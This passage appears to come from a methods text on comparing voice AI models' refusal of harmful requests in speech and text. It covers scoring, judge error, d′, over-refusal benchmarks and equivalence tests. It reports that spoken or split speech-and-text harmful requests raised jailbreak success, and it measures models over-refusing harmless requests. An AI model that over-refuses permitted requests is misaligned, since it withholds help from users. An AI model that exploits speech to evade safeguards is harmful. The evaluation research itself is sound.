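C-RR = refusals of understood requests ÷ understood requests

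They combined the two into a single score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer:

Safety-score = (1 − C-ASR) × (1 + λ × C-RR) ÷ (1 + λ), with λ = 0.5

For the model MiniCPM-o-2.6, typed requests gave a C-ASR of 15.6% and a C-RR of 66.5%. When a synthetic voice spoke the harmful phrase alongside a typed instruction, the C-ASR rose to 49.8%, the C-RR fell to 38.7%, and the Safety-score fell from 0.75 to 0.40. Mishearing can't easily explain such a large difference, because both conditions include only requests that passed the comprehension check. But as in RedVox, splitting the request between speech and text may account for some of it.

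The combined score hides differences that matter for a study of refusals. A model with no harmful answers and a C-RR of 43% gets the same score, 0.81, as a model with 10% harmful answers and a C-RR of 70%. A comparison of speech and text should therefore report the two rates separately.

Pan and colleagues also measured how much a model's safety varies between versions of the same requests. Their cross-modal safety consistency score (CMSC-score) uses the standard deviation σ of the Safety-scores:

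CMSC-score = e^(−ασ), with α = 5

A CMSC-score of 1 means that every version was equally safe. With only two versions, σ is half the difference between their Safety-scores. MiniCPM-o-2.6's scores of 0.75 and 0.40 give a σ of 0.175 and a CMSC-score of about 0.42. The result would be the same if speech had been the safer form, because the standard deviation doesn't show which score is higher. A model can also get a high CMSC-score by being about equally unsafe in every form. Unified-IO2 had the highest CMSC-score of the eleven models tested, 0.83, and the lowest average Safety-score, 0.30.

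The strongest argument against conditioning is that the spoken and typed requests being compared no longer match. A model may understand nearly all the typed requests but only some of the spoken ones, and the ones it mishears are unlikely to be random. Suppose 80 of 100 requests use common words and 20 use drug names or slang. In text, the model understands all 100 and refuses 76 of the common ones and 14 of the unusual ones. In speech, it again refuses 76 of the common ones, but it mishears every unusual one and answers off topic.

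| Requests included | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 76 of 100 (76%) | −14 points |
| Those understood in each modality | 90 of 100 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | +5 points |
| Those understood in both | 76 of 80 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 0 points |

The conditional rates make speech look 5 points safer, although the model handled every request it understood the same way in speech and in text. The difference arises only because the speech rate leaves out the 20 requests that are hardest to refuse. Comparing only requests understood in both modalities fixes this, but the comparison then excludes drug names and slang. All three rows are worth publishing, along with the share of requests understood in each modality.

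The comprehension check can also give wrong results. Pan and colleagues ask the harmless question and make the harmful request in separate runs, so a model may understand a recording in one and not in the other. A cautious model might also decline to describe an alarming recording. The researcher would then count it as not having understood, and exclude some of the requests it most clearly recognises as harmful.

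Judging comprehension from the answer to the harmful request has a different flaw, which is that the judge can mistake a refusal for understanding. An earlier version of *Omni-SafetyBench* used this method and instructed the judge to treat a refusal on safety grounds as evidence of understanding. A model that refused every unclear recording on those grounds would therefore appear to understand them all, and each refusal would raise its conditional refusal rate.

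### How a judge can create a gap

Errors by the judge can produce a gap between speech and text when the model has none. Two properties of the judge matter. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The refusal rate that the researcher observes is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

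Suppose the model truly refuses 90% of harmful requests in both speech and text. The judge's specificity is 0.95 in both, but its sensitivity is 0.98 for text and 0.94 for speech.

text: 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.887

speech: 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.851

The researcher sees 88.7% for text and 85.1% for speech, a gap of −3.6 points that comes entirely from the judge. Testing more requests narrows the confidence interval around this gap but doesn't correct the error.

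Such a difference in sensitivity is plausible when the model answers aloud. Spoken refusals may be shorter and more casual ("let's talk about something else"), and the judge usually reads a transcript, where a transcription error may have turned "I can't help" into "I can help". The risk is smaller when the model answers in writing, but the model may still word its answers to spoken requests differently from its answers to written ones.

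The remedy is to have people label a sample of the answers from each modality. They should see each answer as text beside the typed request, in random order, without knowing the modality or the judge's label. Someone should first correct the transcripts of spoken answers against the sound, so that a transcription error doesn't mislead the people as well as the judge. Two people should label each answer independently, and a third can settle disagreements. The researcher can then estimate sensitivity and specificity for each modality and correct the observed rates:

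true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For speech in the example, this gives (0.851 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.94 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.90, the true rate.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 true refusals from each modality, the estimated difference between sensitivities of 0.98 and 0.94 would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the researcher could easily miss it. With 500 from each, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The confidence interval for the corrected gap also has to include the uncertainty in these estimates.

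Published checks of judges tend to be smaller than this, or to pool the modalities. For *Omni-SafetyBench*, three people labelled 500 answers drawn from all models and types of input. The five-model vote matched their labels on 92.8% of decisions about refusal and 89.6% of decisions about harm. Agreement was good, but the pooled figures don't show whether the judges did worse on answers to speech. Jordan hid the model and the experimental condition from the two judges, then labelled 100 answers without seeing their verdicts. Where the two judges agreed with each other, Jordan's labels matched theirs on 91.0% of answers.

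Jordan also found that the judges disagreed more often in some conditions than in others, and so kept every conversation instead of dropping the disputed ones. The same caution applies when comparing speech with text, because if judges disagree more about spoken answers, dropping the disputed cases removes more of the speech results than of the text results.

Ceccatelli and colleagues had two people check 180 answers. Agreement between the judge and the people was 87.8% for recordings in one language, but 76.7% for recordings that mixed German and Italian. The same judge's accuracy can evidently vary with the kind of input, even within one study.

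Their sample also shows how a good check can mislead. They picked 60 answers from each of the judge's three labels, to make sure that the rarer ones were well represented. Two people labelled each answer, giving 360 comparisons:

| Judge's label | People: refusal | People: deflection | People: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Deflection | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Harmful | 0 | 23 | 97 |

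Calculated directly from the table, the judge's specificity is 94.5%, because it labelled as refusals only 14 of the 253 answers that people called something else. But refusals make up a third of this sample and 81.5% of the judge's labels for single-language recordings. If 14 in every 120 of those refusal labels are wrong, the specificity is only about 66% and the true refusal rate is about 72%. This estimate is rough because most of the sample came from mixed-language recordings or recordings with invented words, where off-topic answers are more common. Still, it shows why a researcher must weight such a sample to match the real mix of answers.

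The judge confused refusals with harmful answers in only 2 of the 360 comparisons, so its labelling errors hardly affect the unsafe-answer rates in *SpeechJBB*. They do affect the refusal rate, because the judge labelled some off-topic answers as refusals.

### Why harmless requests are needed

Even a perfectly measured refusal rate does not show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, can separate this ability from a general tendency to refuse.

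The theory treats each request as producing some level of apparent harmfulness inside the model, and the model refuses when that level passes a threshold. Harmful requests produce higher levels on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, both follow bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A large d′ means that the model distinguishes the groups well. The formula is:

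d′ = z(refusal rate for harmful requests) − z(refusal rate for harmless requests)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in text, and 90% and 5% in speech.

text: z(0.95) − z(0.10) = 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93

speech: z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93

The model refuses harmful requests 5 percentage points less often in speech than in text, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in both. Only its threshold differs, so it needs a stronger sign of harm before it refuses a spoken request. If it had refused 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless spoken requests, d′ would have fallen to 2.56, meaning that the model was worse at telling them apart in speech.

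If only the threshold has moved, a developer could restore the 95% refusal rate for harmful requests by making the model more cautious with speech, though it would again refuse 10% of harmless ones. If d′ has fallen, the same change would make the model refuse more harmless requests than it does in text, so the developer would need to improve how well it recognises harm in speech. The gap matters in both cases because more harmful requests get through. To tell the two cases apart, a full comparison tests both harmful and harmless requests.

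Researchers can't tell from one pair of rates whether the bell curves have equal widths, and a rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite unless they adjust it. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each modality, the difference between two values of d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.4, as large as the drop from 2.93 to 2.56. d′ also depends on how alarming the harmless requests seem, so researchers have to use the same ones in speech and in text.

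*SpeechJBB* includes 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. For example, one asks for a program that encrypts a user's files, while its harmful counterpart asks for ransomware. The table shows refusal rates for single-language speech and the d′ values calculated from them.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 11.6% | 2.67 |
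| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 22.5% | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6% | 19.4% | 2.47 |
| Voxtral | 51.4% | 2.0% | 2.09 |
| Gemma 3n | 95.0% | 39.4% | 1.91 |
| SALMoNN | 72.0% | 61.8% | 0.28 |

SALMoNN refuses most requests, harmful or harmless, and barely distinguishes the two. Voxtral distinguishes them fairly well but rarely refuses anything, so SALMoNN looks more than 20 points safer when only harmful requests are counted. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same d′, so Gemini's 4-point lead on harmful requests seems to reflect a lower threshold for refusing, which also leads it to refuse nearly twice as many harmless requests. *SpeechJBB* has no typed condition, so it can compare models with each other but can't show how any model's behaviour changes between text and speech.

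### Over-refusal in AOR-Bench

The harmless prompts in *SpeechJBB* are harmless because of their words, while those in AOR-Bench are harmless because of the background sound, which typed words alone can't reproduce.

Yang and colleagues wrote scripts for 50 scenes in six categories: agriculture, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They generated videos of the scenes and kept only the sound. They used a language model to write sentences that would be alarming alone but innocent in the scene, and used votes from several other models to check whether each combination was harmless. Ten sentences per scene gave 500 recordings, and versions with other voices, emotions and speeds brought the total to 3,000.

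Three people checked 50 of the recordings. They judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful without the background and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless. A perfect model would therefore refuse slightly less than 100% of the sentences without the background and answer slightly less than 100% of the full recordings.

Over-refusal rates among 12 models ranged from 18% for Qwen2-Audio to 66% for Gemini 2.5. A model can have a low rate because it seldom refuses any request, harmful or not. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only 20.2% of the harmless recordings, but its combined score implies that it refused only about 26% of the harmful ones. Its d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, works out at about 0.2, compared with about 1.9 for Qwen2-Audio.

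When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background sounds, average over-refusal fell in every model. They concluded that the models make too little use of the background when deciding whether to refuse. The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to recognise the sounds or recognised them but gave them too little weight. Asking GPT-Audio to reason through the background and the speech before answering also cut its over-refusal, from 43.0% to 18.0%. Yang and colleagues reported only over-refusal for this test, so part of the drop could come from a higher threshold for refusing, which would also let more harmful requests through.

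The voice made a difference too, but the effects varied from model to model. Faster speech raised over-refusal in Gemini 2.5 and lowered it in MiMo-V2-Omni. Emotion had small effects in opposite directions:

| Over-refusal rate | Neutral | Happy | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 65.8% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% |

Changing from a male to a female voice lowered the rate from 48.1% to 41.7% in MiMo-V2-Omni and from 49.8% to 41.8% in Qwen3-Omni. Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models, and some of these differences may be chance. If each version had 500 recordings, a difference of 3 points would be about one standard error, before accounting for the ten sentences that share each background. The 8-point change in Qwen3-Omni is less likely to be chance.

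AOR-Bench doesn't include typed versions of its requests, so it can't show whether a model over-refuses more in speech than in text. But its results do mean that, in a test of that question, the harmful and harmless requests need the same voices, speed and tone. If a man read the harmful requests to Qwen3-Omni and a woman read the harmless ones, the lower over-refusal rate for her voice would raise d′, and the model would seem better at recognising harm than it is.

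## Difference, non-inferiority and equivalence

After matching the requests and scoring the answers, researchers have one refusal rate for text and another for speech. Part of the gap between them is due to chance, because a fresh set of requests would have given a slightly different gap, so researchers use a statistical test to decide what they can claim. The test they need depends on whether they want to show that the model refuses spoken and typed requests at different rates (difference), that it refuses spoken requests at most slightly less often than typed ones (non-inferiority), or that the two rates are practically the same (equivalence).

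### The hypotheses

In every test, researchers reject a null hypothesis in favor of the alternative only if their results would be unlikely if the null were true. Let Δ be the true gap (speech minus text) across all the requests the test set represents, and let M be the margin, the largest gap the researchers decided in advance to accept.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
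| Difference | Δ = 0 | Δ ≠ 0 |
| Non-inferiority | Δ ≤ −M | Δ > −M |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −M or Δ ≥ M | −M < Δ < M |

In a difference test, researchers assume that there is no gap between speech and text and look for evidence of one. In a non-inferiority test, they assume that speech is worse than text by at least the margin and look for evidence that it is not that much worse. If the margin is 5 points and the model refuses 90% of text requests, the null hypothesis is that it refuses at most 85% of spoken requests. In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the rates differ by at least the margin, and they have to rule out a gap that large in either direction.

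The choice of null hypothesis matters most when there is little data, because researchers then can't reject any of the three. A difference test leaves them assuming that speech is as safe as text, while a non-inferiority test leaves them assuming that speech may be unacceptably worse, which is a more sensible default for a safety claim.

The usual equivalence test is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It comes from drug regulation, where a company may need to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the procedure while working at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He split the null hypothesis into its two halves, Δ ≤ −M and Δ ≥ M, and concluded that two drugs were equivalent only if he could reject both. For refusal rates from a reasonably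 large test, the calculation is:

z₁ = (gap + M) ÷ standard error

z₂ = (M − gap) ÷ standard error

Both values must be at least 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. Researchers then have at most a 5% chance of declaring equivalence when the true gap is at least as large as the margin. A non-inferiority test uses only z₁.

### Why a non-significant difference does not establish parity

Suppose a researcher tests 20 harmful requests in both text and speech. The model refuses 18 in text and 16 in speech, with three refused only in text and one only in speech. The gap in refusal rates (speech minus text) is −10 points, but a difference test gives a p-value of 0.63. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably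 compatible with the results, runs from roughly −29 to +9 points. The researcher has not shown that speech and text are alike, because the test was too small to tell.

A test with very few requests can easily miss a real difference in how safely a voice model handles speech and text, so a non-significant difference does not show parity. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on measuring the confidence of language models, argues that in evaluations generally, observing no effect does not establish that two conditions agree. It recommends TOST with a margin fixed in advance and the same test items in both conditions.

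Schuirmann showed that researchers can reach absurd conclusions if they treat a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence whenever the study was large enough to detect an important difference. This reasoning is common, and drug researchers used to rely on it. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and they estimated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann called this the power approach.

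In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is sufficient, so the drugs count as equivalent under the power approach. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference becomes significant and the drugs no longer count as equivalent, even though there is now better evidence that the difference is about 10, well within the margin. TOST leads to the opposite conclusion in both cases, because it can rule out a difference of 20 when the standard error is 2 but not when it is 6.

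The power approach also has an unpredictable error rate. Schuirmann calculated that the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one, and that the maximum would approach 20% as studies grew. In very precise studies this chance fell almost to zero, but so did the chance of correctly declaring equivalence when the drugs differed only slightly.

### Comparing the confidence interval with the margin

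Researchers can run all three tests by checking where the confidence interval lies. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant. If the whole interval lies above −M, speech is non-inferior. If the whole interval lies between −M and +M, speech and text are equivalent.

The width of the interval depends on how strict the test is. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) recommends a 95% interval for non-inferiority, which gives a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. Schuirmann's TOST at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval, because 5% lies beyond each end. Both conventions are reasonable, but researchers should choose one before seeing the results. The table below uses 95% intervals and a margin of 5 points.

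| 95% interval for the gap | Difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +1.5 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | Speech refused less often | Yes | Yes |
| −8 to +3 | Not shown | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| −8 to −2 | Speech refused less often | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −6 | Speech refused less often | No, worse by more than 5 points | No |
| +2 to +8 | Speech refused more often | Yes | Inconclusive |

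In the second row, speech is both significantly worse than text and non-inferior to it. Both can be true because "non-inferior" means only that speech is not worse by as much as the margin. FDA includes a case like this among its examples. A report should state both findings, since a reader who sees only "non-inferior" may take it to mean "no worse".

In the third and fourth rows, the interval contains −5, so the true gap could be on either side of the margin. These results are inconclusive and don't prove that speech is unacceptably worse. As Schuirmann wrote about drugs, a further study might still establish equivalence. Only the fifth row shows that the gap is too large, because its whole interval lies below −5.

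*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 difficult science questions, using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from whether its answer was right. With a margin of 0.015, all three comparisons were inconclusive. In the comparison of two temperature settings, the interval excluded zero, so the direction of the difference was clear, but it was unclear whether the difference was small enough to ignore, as in the fourth row of the table.

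### The paired two-by-two table

Because the model receives the same request in text and in speech, each request gives a pair of results. There are four possibilities:

| | Refused in speech | Not refused in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in text | a | b |
| Not refused in text | c | d |

The b requests that the model refused only in text and the c requests that it refused only in speech are the discordant pairs. With n pairs in total, the refusal rate is (a + b)/n for text and (a + c)/n for speech. Subtracting the first from the second removes a:

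gap = (c − b) ÷ n

For the standard error, give each request a score of −1 if the model refused it only in text, +1 if it refused it only in speech, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores. Their variance is (b + c)/n minus the square of the gap, and dividing by n and taking the square root gives:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This approximation is unreliable when there are very few discordant pairs. If the model gave the same result in speech and in text on every request, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty about the gap.

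Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise, because requests range from blatant to borderline and the model tends to treat each one similarly in both forms. If 1,000 requests give a = 855, b = 45, c = 25 and d = 75, the refusal rates are 90% for text and 88% for speech. The paired standard error is 0.83 points, which gives an interval of −3.6 to −0.4 points for speech minus text. If a researcher treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of requests, the standard error would be 1.40 points and the interval −4.7 to +0.7, so the difference would no longer be significant.

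Readers need b and c as well as the two refusal rates to calculate the paired standard error. Researchers should publish the whole table, which is only four numbers.

The standard difference test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs. If the model is equally likely to refuse speech and text, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side. A split of 45 to 25 would then be fairly unusual, with a p-value of about 0.02.

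McNemar's test does not measure the size of the gap. If the same 45 and 25 discordant pairs came from 10,000 requests instead of 1,000, the gap would be −0.2 points instead of −2, but the p-value would be the same. A high p-value also does not mean that the model treated each request the same way in speech and in text. If 100 requests were refused only in text and another 100 only in speech, the p-value would be 1, even though the form changed the result for 200 requests. Changes cancelled out in this way in Li and colleagues' experiment with silent recordings.

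### The same gap with different verdicts

These two invented datasets both have refusal rates of 90% for text and 88% for speech.

| | 1,000 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused only in text (b) | 45 | 9 |
| Refused only in speech (c) | 25 | 5 |
| Gap | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Standard error | 0.83 points | 1.87 points |
| 95% interval | −3.6 to −0.4 | −5.7 to +1.7 |
| McNemar's test | p = 0.02 | p = 0.42 |
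| Non-inferior at 5 points? | Yes | Not shown |
| Non-inferior at 3 points? | Not shown | Not shown |

With 1,000 requests, speech is significantly worse than text, but the gap is probably no larger than 3.6 points. Speech is therefore non-inferior at a margin of 5 points but not at a margin of 3. With 200 requests, the difference is not significant, but the true gap could be as large as 5.7 points, so non-inferiority is not shown at either margin. The smaller study would still not show non-inferiority with a 90% interval, because the lower limit would be slightly below −5 points.

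If 5 points was the right margin, there is better evidence that the gap is acceptable for the first model than for the second, although someone who looked only at the p-values would conclude that the second model is safe and the first is not. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because otherwise they could make the result pass by choosing 5 instead of 3.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports real results like those of the larger dataset, but it compares two languages instead of speech and text. Choi and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles in English and Korean to see whether the language affected accuracy. Eight kinds of puzzle had the same structure and difficulty settings in both languages, with 2,400 puzzles in each language. The researchers set a margin of 10 percentage points before testing and applied TOST to 12 models. The gaps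 (English minus Korean) ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 models passed.

For three kinds of puzzle, the English and Korean versions matched item by item, giving 900 pairs per model. All 12 models again passed the equivalence test, but McNemar's test found a significant difference in four of them:

| Model | English minus Korean | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +4.8 points | p = 0.01 |
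| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.3 points | p = 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 | +2.4 points | p = 0.04 |
| EXAONE-4.0 | −3.2 points | p = 0.04 |

Choi and colleagues described these results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". They also cautioned that equivalence within 10 points does not mean equal accuracy.

The evidence for the differences is weaker than it appears in the table. Choi and colleagues corrected the equivalence tests for the number of models but not the McNemar tests, and among 12 models a few p-values below 0.05 can easily arise by chance. With the same correction, none of the four differences would be significant. The findings of equivalence also depend on the wide margin. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reported results imply a 90% interval reaching almost 8 points, so the model would have failed the equivalence test at a margin of 5 points. A margin of 10 points suited a benchmark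 whose difficulty levels were defined to within 10 points, but that does not justify using it for refusals.

### Matching the test to the claim

A developer who wants to show that safety training carries over to speech should use a non-inferiority test on the refusal rate for harmful requests, because refusing spoken requests more often than typed ones doesn't count against the claim. An equivalence test would reject the claim if the refusal rate were, for example, 8 percentage points higher for speech.

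A model could pass this test by refusing every spoken request, so the developer also needs a second non-inferiority test, on harmless requests. Here a higher refusal rate is worse, so the inequality changes direction. If Δₕ is the over-refusal rate in speech minus the over-refusal rate in text, and Mₕ is its margin, the hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: Δₕ ≥ Mₕ

alternative hypothesis: Δₕ < Mₕ

The developer must show that the upper limit of the interval is below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval of −1 to +3 passes and an interval of +2 to +7 does not. The two margins need not be equal, because a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal are not equally serious.

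Together, the two tests detect a large change in the model's threshold for refusing. The model fails the first test if the threshold is much higher for speech, and the second if it is much lower.

Equivalence is the right test for the claim that it makes no practical difference whether a request is spoken or written. If a developer wanted to skip future speech tests and rely on text results, a gap in either direction would make those results misleading. Passing both non-inferiority tests isn't enough, because a model whose refusal rate was 10 points higher for harmful requests and 10 points lower for harmless ones in speech than in text would pass both, despite the large difference in behavior. The FDA similarly cautions that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely supports calling two drugs equivalent or similar.

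Even an equivalence test applies only to the average across requests. A model might refuse spoken requests about drugs 10 percentage points less often than written ones, and spoken requests about fraud 10 points more often. If the test contained equal numbers of both, the overall gap would be zero. A developer who wants to claim equivalence for each topic has to test each topic separately.

### When both tests must pass

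Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. They don't need to do this when their claim requires every test to pass.

Suppose the developer tests harmful and harmless requests at the 2.5% level each and will call the voice model acceptable only if both tests pass. This is a mistake only if the model really fails on at least one of them, for example because its refusal rate for harmful requests is 5 points lower in speech. The chance of passing that test is then at most 2.5%. The chance of passing both tests can't be higher, so the chance of wrongly approving the model is also at most 2.5%. TOST can use the full 5% level for each of its two tests for the same reason.

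A developer that runs several tests needs to correct for multiple comparisons if passing any one of them is enough. Suppose it tests five voices separately, and the true gap for each is exactly at the margin. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one voice passes at the 2.5% level is about 12%. The developer would therefore need a correction before announcing that the model is "non-inferior with a British voice", but not before announcing that it is non-inferior with all five voices, because that claim requires passing every test.

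Choi and colleagues used Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They needed it to make a separate claim about each of the 12 models, but would not have needed it to make only the single claim that all 12 were equivalent.

Requiring every test to pass makes a good model more likely to fail. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Researchers can compensate by testing more requests, but not by dropping a test the model failed.

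### Assay sensitivity

A study can pass a non-inferiority test because models handle harmful requests similarly in speech and text, or because the study could not detect a difference. Drug researchers call the ability to detect such differences assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It points out that two drugs also look similar if neither worked in the trial.

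A lack of assay sensitivity is a separate problem from a small sample. A small study gives a wide interval, so researchers can see that the result is inconclusive. A study without assay sensitivity can give a narrow interval around a misleadingly small gap, and adding more requests of the same kind narrows the interval further.

Easy prompts are one reason a non-inferiority result can hide a large gap. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are so blatant that the model refuses them in both text and speech. Of the other 100, it refuses 90 in text and only 60 in speech. The overall refusal rates are then 99% for text and 96% for speech. If 35 requests were refused only in text and 5 only in speech, the 95% interval for the difference (speech minus text) is −4.2 to −1.8 points, so speech is non-inferior with a 5-point margin. But on the 100 requests that tested the model's judgement, the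 difference is −30 points.

Prompts that the model never refuses in either form hide differences in the same way. Choi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by excluding three models for overall accuracy below 3%. One of them, EXAONE-3.5, solved 0.5% of the directly translated puzzles in English and 0.4% in Korean. It would easily have passed an equivalence test, but only because it could hardly solve the puzzles in either language.

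Noisy scoring also makes unequal conditions look alike. When a judge makes different errors in speech and text, it can create a gap, but when it makes the same errors in both, it shrinks the gap:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each, the observed gap is 60% of the true one. A true gap of −7 points would appear as −4.2, and with enough requests speech would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. For the same reason, FDA warns in its 2016 guidance that careless work is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, where it can produce a false success. In a trial meant to find a difference, careless work tends to make the trial fail.

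Muffled recordings can make a model look less safe or safer in speech than it is, depending on how the judge scores cases where the model fails to understand the request. Researchers therefore can't assume that careless testing would only have made their model look less safe.

The most direct way to check that an experiment can detect a difference is to include a condition known to be worse. FDA's 2001 guideline recommends a similar check for drugs, in which a trial compares the new drug with both an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. Giving seriously ill patients a placebo is often unethical, but researchers who test AI models rarely face that obstacle, so they have less excuse for leaving the check out.

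For refusals, the worse condition could be the same typed requests with a system prompt that stresses helpfulness, which tended to lower refusals in Yang and colleagues' tests. The researchers would first use other requests to confirm that the prompt lowers this model's refusals. They would then compare this condition with ordinary text, using the same requests, judge and margin as in the speech comparison. If the worse condition were also non-inferior to ordinary text, the speech result would mean very little.

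Even a poor test will detect the difference if the weakened model refuses 40 points less often. A condition that is worse by slightly more than the margin is a much better check. Researchers can also replace a known number of refusals with harmful answers before the judge scores the responses. This shows whether the judge detects the harmful answers, but not whether the prompts were hard enough.

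A study that finds a difference needs this check less because, as the 2001 guideline notes, detecting a difference is itself evidence of assay sensitivity. A study that finds a gap of zero provides no such evidence. In the invented dataset with 1,000 requests, speech was significantly worse, so the test could evidently detect a small gap.

### A worse system at the same margin

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalence study at Microsoft that included clearly weaker systems. The systems had to turn written rules for a customer service centre into working software instructions. One rule, for example, might be to raise a customer's priority every ten seconds and end the conversation after three minutes. The study tested whether cheaper models, some helped by additional software, could match the quality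 of more expensive reasoning models working from a single long prompt.

Every system received the same 635 rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each result was valid. Iyer and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 5 points in advance and used a paired TOST (two one-sided tests). They calculated each difference by subtracting the reasoning model's score from the cheaper system's.

| Cheaper system | Reasoning model | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent at 5 points? |
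|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.2 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-chat | Opus 4.6 | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | Not shown |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | Not shown |
| GPT-4.1 | Opus 4.6 | −12.6 | −15.9 to −9.3 | No |

GPT-5.3-chat passed the equivalence test against GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1 did not. Iyer and colleagues argued that this contrast shows that GPT-5.3-chat's result reflects real parity and not low power. Low power would not explain a pass, because a small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass. The contrast is still useful, because GPT-4.1's result is evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the rules and the judge could reveal that a system was worse. Since GPT-4.1 was 8.4 points worse, its result is better evidence that the study could detect a difference of 8 points than one of 5.

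The comparison between GPT-5.3-chat and Opus 4.6 is inconclusive. McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.067), but this does not establish parity. The 90% interval reaches −6.4, so equivalence is not shown at a margin of 5 points. Iyer and colleagues reported that it would hold at 7 points and described the result as "near-parity" rather than a match. That description is fair as long as readers don't take 7 points to be the original margin.

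Even the successful comparison depends on how the results were scored. Besides using the judge, Iyer and colleagues had a program check whether the conditions in each set of instructions exactly matched the correct ones. On this measure, GPT-5.3-chat scored 82.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.2%. The program's strictness may explain part of this difference, since it could mark instructions wrong for arranging the same logic differently. But a difference of 5.0 points can't pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, however many rules the researchers add.

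## Choosing the margin

Suppose a voice model refuses spoken requests 3 percentage points less often than typed ones, and researchers have tested enough requests to know this almost exactly. They can't determine from more data whether 3 points is acceptable. That depends on what the extra answers could lead to, who would be harmed, and what people would lose if the developer withheld the voice model. Researchers express this judgement as a number, the margin, and test whether the gap is smaller.

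Researchers can base the margin on the known effect of the safeguard, the number of extra harmful answers, the ordinary variation between runs, or the decision the result will inform. These choices can give very different margins for the same model.

### M1 and M2 in drug trials

Drug regulators have the most developed method. Where a placebo would be unethical, a company compares its new drug with an existing one. FDA defines two possible margins for such a trial:

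- M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. The new trial has no placebo group, so the company estimates M1 from earlier trials.
- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable.

M2 can never be larger than M1, because a drug worse than the existing one by the whole of M1 would be no better than a placebo.

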